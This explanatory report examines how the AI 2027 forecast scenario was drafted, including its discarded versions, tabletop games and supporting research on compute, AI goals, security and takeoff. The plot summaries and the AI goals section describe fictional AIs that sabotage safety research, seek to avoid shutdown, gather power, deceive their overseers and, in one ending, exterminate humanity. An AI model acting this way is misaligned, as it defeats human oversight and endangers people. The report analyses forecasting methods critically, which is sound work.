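# How the AI 2027 scenario was researched and written

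## The scenario, its authors and its timetable

*AI 2027* is a dated scenario, a month-by-month account of how artificial intelligence might exceed human ability at every kind of mental work and what might follow. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on 3 April 2025. On the main page, the authors call it their best guess, say their goal is "predictive accuracy", and add that they are not recommending the events they describe.

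Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. On the largest questions, such as when advanced AI arrives, whether it shares human goals and how far governments step in, they wrote down roughly what they thought most likely. They then added details that they knew were each improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs end up with. The team did not simply pick the most likely event at every step, because a story built that way would never include an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

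### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability in all areas. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough that the company can run many copies. Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up AI research and advances from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The median of a forecast is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the most likely year.

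AGI is the vaguest of these terms. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column republished from The New York Times, calls it "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence", while Lifland, talking to Filan, used it almost interchangeably with "broadly superhuman AI". Two people who give different years for AGI may therefore mean different events.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, explained at publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work, while 2027, the year in the title, remained his mode. The median and mode differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and a smaller share to every later year has a mode of 2027 but a median some years later. Other members of the team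 had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept the date partly because changing it would have meant a good deal of rewriting.

### Layout and plot

AI 2027 has fifteen dated chapters before the point where the story divides. Five cover mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and the other ten cover January to October 2027, one month each. The authors consider the first five much better grounded, because for that period they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe.

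AI 2027 has about a hundred footnotes before the branch, and expandable notes on topics such as how spies might copy a model out of a data centre. A panel beside the text shows estimates that change as the reader scrolls. Five research supplements on separate pages cover compute (the processing power used for AI), timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. A PDF edition by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turns expandable notes into appendices and the panel into small charts in the margin.

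The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American AI firm, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. Through 2025 and 2026 OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and trains AI agents chiefly to help with its own AI research. In February 2027 China steals the weights of its model Agent-2, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it. Agent-4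 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, the government deploys the new system widely, robot factories multiply, and in 2030 the AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. It goes on to build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers and makes a deal with China's misaligned one. The world grows rich, and the committee holds vast power over it.

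Four milestones show the pace of the race ending. The last column, from the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, gives the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms the company makes in one week with AI help.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 4 |
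| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 has two endings, which is unusual for a forecast. Its authors considered the race ending more likely. Lifland gave Filan several reasons for adding the slowdown ending, though he admitted he was trying to remember which had mattered most. He said the team thought it useful to ask what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that with infinite time they would have portrayed a whole spread of futures, but their resources were limited,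 so they settled for two from one branch point. In a note to the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic and says it does not endorse many of the characters' choices.

### The team

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists five staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director, oversees research and policy recommendations. He previously worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, a researcher, forecasts AI capabilities and ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen, also a researcher, studies the goals and real-world effects of AI agents. He founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and before that did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, a master's student in computer science at Harvard, forecasts the production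 and use of AI chips. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, handles communications and operations. He also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a venture fund that by Alexander's account invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

On the same page the project credits Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean with the content of the scenario and its endings. Vollmer gave feedback throughout and helped with the website and the tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies and AIs). Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is not listed among the staff, and the project describes him as a volunteer who rewrote the content in an engaging style. His name is second of five on the PDF's title page, after Kokotajlo's, perhaps only because the middle three names are in alphabetical order.

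Lifland told Filan how the team divided the work. He, Kokotajlo and Larsen worked full-time, and all three contributed to every part of the story. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Dean worked part-time for most of the project and produced the compute and security forecasts. Towards the end, Lifland turned to the timelines and takeoff forecasts while Larsen did much of the drafting. Alexander spent far less time on the project than any of them, but Lifland thought he was probably a very large contributor to its success.

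Several outsiders contributed work to the project. Nikola Jurkovic co-authored the timelines forecast, the forecasting group FutureSearch supplied independent estimates for three of the research questions, and Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the website.

### From the 2021 essay to publication

Kokotajlo had already published a similar scenario in August 2021, a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that predicted the next five years of AI. He had meant to continue the story through AGI. On the day AI 2027 came out, he told Patel in the podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that he "chickened out" when he reached 2027. AI in the story was then beginning to automate AI research, and the uncertainty had become too confusing, so he deleted the last chapter and published the rest. The essay's reputation for accuracy is a large part of why people paid attention to AI 2027.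 Kokotajlo has since assessed the essay's accuracy himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

The sequel took more than three years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the job limited what he could say in public about the future. The column in The Star says he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race for AGI might unfold. He left in 2024, in the middle of the year according to Alexander, because he was concerned that the company was acting recklessly. Alexander told Patel that Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though OpenAI threatened to take back his stock options.

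Accounts differ on when the new project began. Lifland told Filan that the first version dates from early 2024 and was mostly his own work, with a little help from Kokotajlo. He said Larsen joined about six months later and another nine months passed before publication in April 2025, which puts the start around January 2024. Kokotajlo has also named early 2024, but after comparing memories with Lifland, so his date does not independently confirm Lifland's. Alexander, writing at publication, dated the start to "last summer", meaning the summer of 2024. According to the New York Times column, the project spent "the past year" on its predictions, and nearly a year on them before it brought Alexander in. In *Our first project*, the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog, the team claims only "more than half a year" of working together.

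Some of this is probably because each person was counting different things. Alexander had been volunteering since October 2024. If the project had started that summer, the others would have been forecasting for two to four months when he arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the column's "nearly a year". A January start gives them nine months. Larsen arrived and Kokotajlo left OpenAI around the middle of 2024, and someone who came in October could easily take that as the beginning. Lifland's version therefore fits best, although he gave it more than a year after publication. Its one unresolved problem is that the column has Kokotajlo teaming up with Lifland after leaving OpenAI, whereas Lifland's dates and Alexander's date for the departure put the first draft some months before Kokotajlo left.

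### Sources on the process

Nearly everything known about how the team worked comes from the team itself. The project's website has a short statement of method and a page of credits. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander have given long interviews, from Patel's on launch day to Filan's in 2026, and the team answered readers' questions on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo has added details in forum comments, some of them reconstructed from memory after critics asked. The press has added a few outside observations. The New York Times columnist visited the Berkeley office in the week before publication and watched Kokotajlo write the four milestones on a whiteboard, but he also relied on the team's members for the project's history.

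The website has also changed since April 2025. The AI Futures Project has added notes marked July, November and December 2025, including a correction to a graph and a statement that 2027 was the mode, not the median. A reader who wants to know what AI 2027 claimed at launch has to set these notes aside.

The team appears to have published none of its working papers, which would settle more questions about how the scenario was written. Alexander told Patel that the scenario was "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it, but neither that spreadsheet nor the abandoned drafts are available. The AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists blog posts from a round-up of media reactions through a December update of the forecasting model, and none of their titles suggests drafts or reviewers' comments. The project thanks by name the reviewers who agreed to it, but doesn't record what they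 objected to or what changed as a result. The closest thing to a public rejected version is an alternate branch of the story, linked from the project's credits, by David Abecassis, who contributed early ideas and feedback.

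## Drafting period by period, and the tabletop exercises

According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. According to the PDF edition, they asked "what would happen next" at each step, and started over "many times" until they had a finished scenario that they thought was plausible. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

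China's theft of Agent-2 shows how one period of the published story leads to the next. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50%, so a rival that stole the model could speed up its own research by nearly as much. By the middle of that year, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that may be better guarded. Someone who had decided in advance that China steals the weights might never have noticed this dilemma. In the story, China's leaders wait, and China later steals Agent-2.

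However, the team started with a date for AGI in mind, though they may well have had no particular ending. Kokotajlo has said that they initially set AGI in 2027 because that was his median, and Lifland likewise told Filan that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Asking what would happen next therefore determined how the story reached superhuman AI in 2027 much more than whether it did.

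### Discarded drafts and the spreadsheet

Kokotajlo calls the team's first full attempt the "practice scenario" and says they basically scrapped it. Its takeoff followed a simplified version of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Lifland gave Filan a slightly different account of the first version, saying that much of his early 2024 draft changed but many of its features survived to the end.

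It isn't clear whether the practice scenario and Lifland's draft were the same document. If they were, the team must have discarded the text but kept much of the plot. A new draft written with the old plot in mind is not an independent second attempt, so if the two drafts agree, this mostly shows that the team hadn't changed their minds. Redrafting is better at removing contradictions than at correcting a mistaken belief that all the authors share.

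Alexander told Patel that the scenario was a giant spreadsheet by the time he read it, but he did not say how the team had laid it out. It may have had a row for each period, since the website's panel gives estimates such as computing power and revenue for each date, but this is a guess. A table would also have made it easy to change one event and look for others that no longer fitted. Alexander said that he had been thinking about AI for ten or fifteen years, but that reading the specific story, before he began rewriting it, still made the danger much more concrete and let him see why an arms race with China would follow.

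Starting again took more work as the text grew. Lifland told Filan that the team could adjust the compute figures fairly easily, but moving the story's dates or making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have been a large job. They made few changes of either kind, so late evidence had less influence on the plot than early evidence.

### The race ending, then the slowdown

The team wrote the race ending first, repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. It then returned to the branch point in October 2027 and wrote the slowdown ending, this time asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending went through several versions. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that it was harder overall because the team was trying to reach a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation".

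At the branch, DeepCent is close behind OpenBrain, which already relies on Agent-4 for much of its daily work, including cybersecurity. Lifland told Filan that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because a longer delay required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make.

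In the published version, a short delay is enough. OpenBrain's researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate their story. The president forces the trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. Several people who could try to seize control of the AIs hold back. The AI Futures Project lists luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles" among the ingredients. When Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should in several places, Lifland agreed.

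Much of the later plot is the same in both endings. The American and Chinese AIs strike a secret deal, then jointly design a new AI to enforce it, and both countries install chips that can run only that AI. Both negotiating AIs are misaligned in the race ending, but only the Chinese one is in the slowdown ending. This overlap makes it easier to see what the committee's vote changes.

The AI Futures Project says the authors explored many other branches while writing. The sturdier slowdown is the best documented of the branches they dropped. It may also be the most informative, because they wanted it to work.

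### Scenario planning and working backwards

Companies and governments often use a different method called scenario planning. In a common version, planners choose two important uncertainties, give each two possible values, and write a story for each of the four combinations. They then check whether a strategy would hold up in all four, without having to decide which story is most likely. The AI Futures Project's blog post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* draws a similar distinction. It describes scenario planning as a way to explore the range of possibilities, whereas its own method is to write out a single policy proposal as a story to find the proposal's weak points.

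A four-box grid shows a gap in AI 2027. Suppose the two uncertainties are whether the committee slows down and whether a few months are enough to fix alignment. The race ending covers both boxes in which the committee doesn't slow down, since OpenBrain never stops to attempt the fix. The slowdown ending covers the box in which the committee slows down and a few months are enough. Neither ending covers the box in which it slows down and the time is too short, the case for which the team tried and failed to write a happy ending. Planners working from a grid would have written that story anyway, with an unhappy ending if necessary. Without it, a reader comparing the two endings could easily conclude that voting to slow down is enough, which the team doesn't believe.

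Another method is to choose an end point and work backwards to what must happen first. The slowdown ending leans that way, because it had to end well. The team's later work relies more on this method. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's follow-up to AI 2027 proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. In a scenario to accompany its policy recommendations, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist, so it went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

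That is a sensible way to fix a plan, because a plan can recommend the missing programme. But a forecaster who finds that an agreement depends on technology nobody is building should usually conclude instead that the agreement is less likely.

### The probability of a chain of guesses

Each period in AI 2027 builds on guesses about the periods before it, and the uncertainty multiplies. Suppose a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening provided that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all twenty happen is

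0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. The chance falls below half at the seventh step. At 95% per step, the whole story has a 36% chance, and at 80% about 1%.

The chance that every detail of AI 2027 comes true is lower than 12%. If one step has a 15% chance, roughly Lifland's estimate for the AIs' specific goals, and the other nineteen have 90% each, the chance that everything happens as written is about 2%. The later steps are also less certain than the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project explains that by October 2027 the authors are guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that AI 2027 extends fewer years into the future than his 2021 essay did but passes through more technological transitions, including entirely new AI designs and an intelligence explosion.

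The 2% chance applies to the full sequence of steps, not to the scenario's main warning. Most readers don't care about every step. If ten of the twenty are incidental, the ten that matter have a 35% chance of all happening. A failed step also may not change the outcome. Lifland told Filan that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, disaster is "overdetermined", and that the bioweapon in the race ending is just one specific mechanism. To estimate the chance of an AI takeover, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes that lead to it, including those nobody has written down. The arithmetic is a good reason not to expect the particular events in AI 2027, but it doesn't measure how likely a takeover is.

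A chain of likely steps also tends to run too fast, because it leaves out improbable events that would delay AI, such as wars, crashes and accidents. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen used to work, put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median story. It predicted that AI 2027 would look too fast in hindsight for this reason. Lifland told Filan that the team probably should have included more improbable events, though each one would have given critics something to attack.

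### Kokotajlo's defence of writing a full story

Kokotajlo accepts most of this. He told Asterisk in 2026 that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, because each layer of speculation lowers the probability, and that its author is bound to get a lot wrong. He sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people give probabilities for specific events by specific dates. Writing the story out, he argued, can make a possibility seem more plausible than expected, because each step turns out to make sense, or less plausible, because the author can't fix the plot holes. It can also raise questions nobody has asked yet, and it gives people who disagree something more definite to argue about than "fast" or "slow" takeoff.

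The team's own work supports the claim about plot holes. When the team noticed that the technology for checking a US–China agreement was missing, they changed both the story and their policy priorities. Their failed attempts at a sturdier slowdown are weaker evidence. These suggest that it is hard to rescue a world in which Agent-4 is already at work and DeepCent is two months behind, but they are less informative about a slowdown that began a year earlier, which would face different obstacles.

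Kokotajlo's example of an unasked question comes from the 2021 essay. He thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings and desires only when he reached the part of the story in which huge numbers of people talk to them. He guessed that companies would begin with flat denials and that market forces would push them towards more interesting answers. He later judged this partly right, since the denials came first and did not last, but he thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

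A story without plot holes can still be false. The same essay predicted that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026. Each event followed plausibly from the last, but Kokotajlo told Asterisk that the prediction failed. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, and hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to process the images. He said he should have done more "napkin math" on the business side. A rough cost estimate could have caught that mistake, but he didn't need one to write a coherent story.

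The AI Futures Project concedes that a writer can become more confident while glossing over the confusing parts, and can become too attached to one version of the future. Psychologists have also found that people rate easily imagined events as more likely. The scenario format also hides uncertainty, since an author can't gracefully write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Footnotes and expandable notes help show that uncertainty if people read them.

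### The tabletop exercises

The team also explored the story by having people play it. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the AI's weights and can run its own version. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

The authors chose April 2027 because it is the last point in their story that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think that major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates research engineering, and that no company is likely in the near future to have security good enough to stop China. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, so many more outcomes become possible.

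Most games end when superintelligence is developed. In some, governments do little and cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists.

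The website gives three figures for the number of games. In the credits, the AI Futures Project says that experience from "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people informed the scenario. Later on the same page, it says the team has developed and run over 30. The introduction to the scenario gives approximately 25. All three can be true, because "more than a dozen" is only a minimum, and the figure of over 30 may include games played too late to influence the text. About 25 is the best figure for the games behind the scenario, unless some of them were unusually large. Thirteen games of 8 to 14 players have room for at most 182 people, which is too few for "hundreds", while 25 games have room for 200 to 350.

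An author controls every character and may, without noticing, have one pass up an obvious advantage because the plot requires it. The AI Futures Project tells writers to ask whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A tabletop exercise should bring the story closer to equilibrium because each player looks after only one role. One reader of the post objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs and export controls. People who play a government as a sensible strategist may miss such behavior.

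### What the exercises can test

Every game begins in the scenario's April 2027, so the games can't test the scenario's account of earlier events. The players can't discover that superhuman coders take until 2035, or that OpenBrain's security holds, because the organisers have already told them otherwise. Most games end in superintelligence, but that isn't strong evidence for a fast takeoff, because research is already accelerating at the start and the organisers want the game to finish in four hours.

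Whether the AI shares human goals can also be one of a game's starting assumptions. One participant has described a later game in which the person playing the AI drew its goals from a set that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. China's government was competent and very worried about AI in that game, and the AIs won easily. In an earlier game, the American government had those qualities and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. Two games can't establish much, but they fit the suspicion that the starting assumptions strongly affect who wins.

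The exercises are more useful for testing what follows from the premises. Players may find moves that the authors overlooked, or refuse to do what their character does in the story. If people starting from the same April sometimes end up with an obedient AI and sometimes with a world war, the race ending is one of many possible continuations. We can't estimate its probability from the games, because the players are not the officials and executives who would make the decisions, and many of the players already worked on AI or policy. The AI Futures Project describes the results with words like "sometimes" and "in a few cases", and doesn't link any event in the published story to a particular game.

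RAND, an American policy research organisation, also gives players a fixed starting point in its Day After AGI exercises. Participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council and must recommend a response to a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. The fixed scenario is less of a problem here because RAND wants to know how the government should respond if the crisis happens. It becomes a problem when someone uses the results to argue that the crisis is likely.

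The best published comparison is Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants explore a range of plausible AI futures. Its designers developed it in 2018 and revised it in February 2020 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, or a little over four and a half hours each, which is close to the length of the AI 2027 exercise. The game stayed largely the same throughout, which makes it more reasonable to look for patterns across sessions.

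Even so, the evidence is less direct than the number of games suggests. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports lessons that researchers gathered from the game's facilitators, partly to learn how running the game had changed the facilitators' views. People who have watched dozens of games may notice patterns that a single player would miss, but they may also more readily remember the sessions that confirmed what they already thought. The lessons are meant for newcomers to AI risk and people who advise decision-makers, a more modest use than forecasting. For AI 2027, a simple table of who played in each of the 25 or so games and how it ended would let outsiders see how often players starting in April 2027 reached something like the race ending.

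## The research supplements and how far the story rests on them

The team relied on its own research to decide whether and when somebody would build a superhuman coder, because the tabletop games couldn't help with that question. It published this research with AI 2027 as the five supplements.

Authors can use a forecast in a story in three ways. They can use it as an input and copy its result into the plot, so a different result would have produced a different plot. They can use it to check a guess they have already made, and change the plot only if the forecast and the guess are far apart. Or they can write it afterwards to justify a choice they no longer intend to change. Readers of the website can't tell these uses apart, because each looks like a passage of story with a link to some calculations. A mistake in the calculations has already affected the plot if the forecast was an input,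 but not if it was a justification, because then the plot rests on whatever persuaded the authors before they did the calculations.

When readers asked how much the supplements had shaped the story, Kokotajlo went through them with Lifland and tried to reconstruct what had happened. They remembered going back and forth between the story and the supplements for months while their views shifted, but they weren't sure about a few points.

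### Compute

The clearest input is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimates how much AI computing power the world will have by December 2027, who will control it and how the leading company will use its share. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Dean expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, which together multiply computing power by roughly 2.25 a year. Memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limit production. He also expects the leading company's share to rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, so its own computing power would grow about fortyfold in three years.

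The scenario's figure for Agent-1's training compute comes from such estimates. Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has about 18 million H100-equivalents. The company controls 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training, or about 650,000 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run for eight months at 30% of full speed, they do about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the number given in the scenario. China's 12% of world compute and OpenBrain's 20% come from the same forecast. Kokotajlo says the first version of the forecast dates from early 2024 and that the team put results from it and later versions straight into the story. However, Dean's table gives the leading company $45 billion of revenue in 2026, while the panel beside the scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion.

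Dean describes his estimates of production and ownership as relatively independent of AI 2027, and the rest of his forecast as far more conditional on it. For example, he projects that the leading company's best model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 even as it becomes superintelligent, because in the story AIs make algorithms vastly more efficient. His estimates of how many superintelligent AIs the company can run, and how fast, depend on that shrinkage. These estimates help describe an intelligence explosion, but they can't be evidence that one will happen.

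### AI goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) was also an input, though a much softer one. It lists six kinds of goal that an AI like Agent-3 might acquire in training. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated the chance that each kind would feature prominently in the AI's behaviour. Each person's estimates add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals.

| Possible goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
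|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of the rules or intentions | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting high scores or rewards | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, such as knowledge, resources or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo explains proxies with an experiment on a small neural network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top-right corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same reward, so training had not favoured the goal the researchers wanted. Knowledge, resources and power are a special case because they help with almost any task. An AI that earns rewards on thousands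 of tasks might come to want them for their own sake.

In the scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its written rules. Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. An expandable note in the September 2027 chapter describes the progression and links to the supplement. Kokotajlo says early versions of the supplement were basically responsible for the choice of goals. Lifland likewise told Filan that the team didn't know what goals to give the AIs, so it wrote out the hypotheses and put the one that seemed most likely into the story.

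No trend or calculation supports the choice, and the three authors disagree widely. Kokotajlo puts the probability of an AI that cares about reward at 50%, and Larsen puts it at 5%. Kokotajlo presents the main argument for such an AI, that training will keep adjusting any AI that passes up reward for something else. He also gives the counterargument that evolution and learning have shaped humans in a similar way, yet few are obsessed with their own reinforcement. A different choice might have changed the plot a good deal, because an Agent-4 that only wanted high scores would perhaps have had less reason to build a successor that served its long-term aims.

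### Security

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how well the American and Chinese projects can protect their models, how good AIs become at hacking, and how likely an AI is to take over the servers it runs on. He uses RAND's five security levels. A company at level 3 can resist criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. At level 4 it can resist ordinary state-agency operations with budgets of up to $10 million, and at level 5 it can resist the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Dean puts OpenBrain's protection of its model weights at level 3 at the end of 2026 and at level 5 a year later, and in the scenario China steals Agent-2 between those dates.

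Some of the evidence comes from two polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030. This supports the scenario's prediction of a theft, but not its date of February 2027. Seventeen respondents agreed that no company would reach level 5 without government pressure and help.

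Dean's second poll, in January 2025, had ten participants, and he adjusted some of their answers to fit the story. They gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project, would reach level 5 before 2028. He has the leading American project reach it around the end of 2027, because the scenario has faster AI progress and a more active government than the participants were presumably picturing. They gave a 46.9% chance that the American government would learn of a theft within a month, and he assumes that it does. Estimating what would happen in a particular fast-moving world is reasonable, but the adjusted figures no longer give the story much independent support, because he adjusted them to fit it.

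The hacking estimates depend on the story in another way. Dean starts from scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems from professional competitions. He expects AIs to solve all of them by the end of 2026 and assumes that hacking skill then grows in line with the speed-up of AI research.

Kokotajlo describes the security work as somewhere between a check on the story and an input to it. It caused no large changes to the plot, but it confirmed that the theft was likely and informed decisions about events such as the cyberattacks.

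### Takeoff

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimates how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence. Under the full definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

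For each pair of milestones, they estimate how long humans would take to get from the first to the second without AI help or more computing power. Then they shorten that time according to how much the AIs speed up research.

For example, a superhuman AI researcher must be good at deciding what to study, as well as at coding. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, because the first AI to master coding may already have the other skills. They give a 25% chance that the missing skills only need new training exercises, which would take human engineers about two years to build. The remaining 60% covers harder cases, which take about five years because the training needs much more computing power or scientists must invent a new method. If there is a gap, their overall median for closing it is four years.

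The AIs make research 5 times faster at the start of this period and 25 times faster at the end. Suppose the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work. The calendar time T then follows from the human-only time H and the multipliers a and b at the start and end:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

With H = 4, a = 5 and b = 25, this comes to 0.4 years, or almost five months. Adding the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median a little, and their simulation gives 0.3 years. That puts the superhuman AI researcher in July 2027. The formula also reproduces their medians for the two later gaps: it converts 19 years of human work to 0.3 years and 95 years to 0.16 years.

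| Milestone | Human-only time from the previous one | Forecast median (80% interval) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, if there is a gap | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

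The intervals are very wide. Even if a superhuman coder arrives on schedule, the forecast gives about a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, though it assumes that training compute stops growing.

These dates depend heavily on the multipliers, since halving both would double the calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the multiplier of 5 by combining estimates for several factors. With almost instant coding, a company could concentrate its chips on the most promising project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2) and design more informative tests (1.1 to 1.5). But identical copies share blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. The product is about 5.8, and they settled on 5.

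The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high, so they used two estimates based partly on surveys, 26 and 24, and settled on 25. The close agreement surprised them, but it is less impressive than it looks because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the company's best. That factor comes from eight of their friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Still, their choice of 25 over 417 suggests they weren't trying to make the takeoff as fast as possible.

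The 19 years of human work before a superintelligent AI researcher come from an assumption about diminishing returns. If it takes ten years' worth of research to automate the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best at superhuman speed, the total grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The supplement defines the next gap as twice as large, so the total must grow by half two more times, to about 34 years, or 19 more. If the second step took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60.

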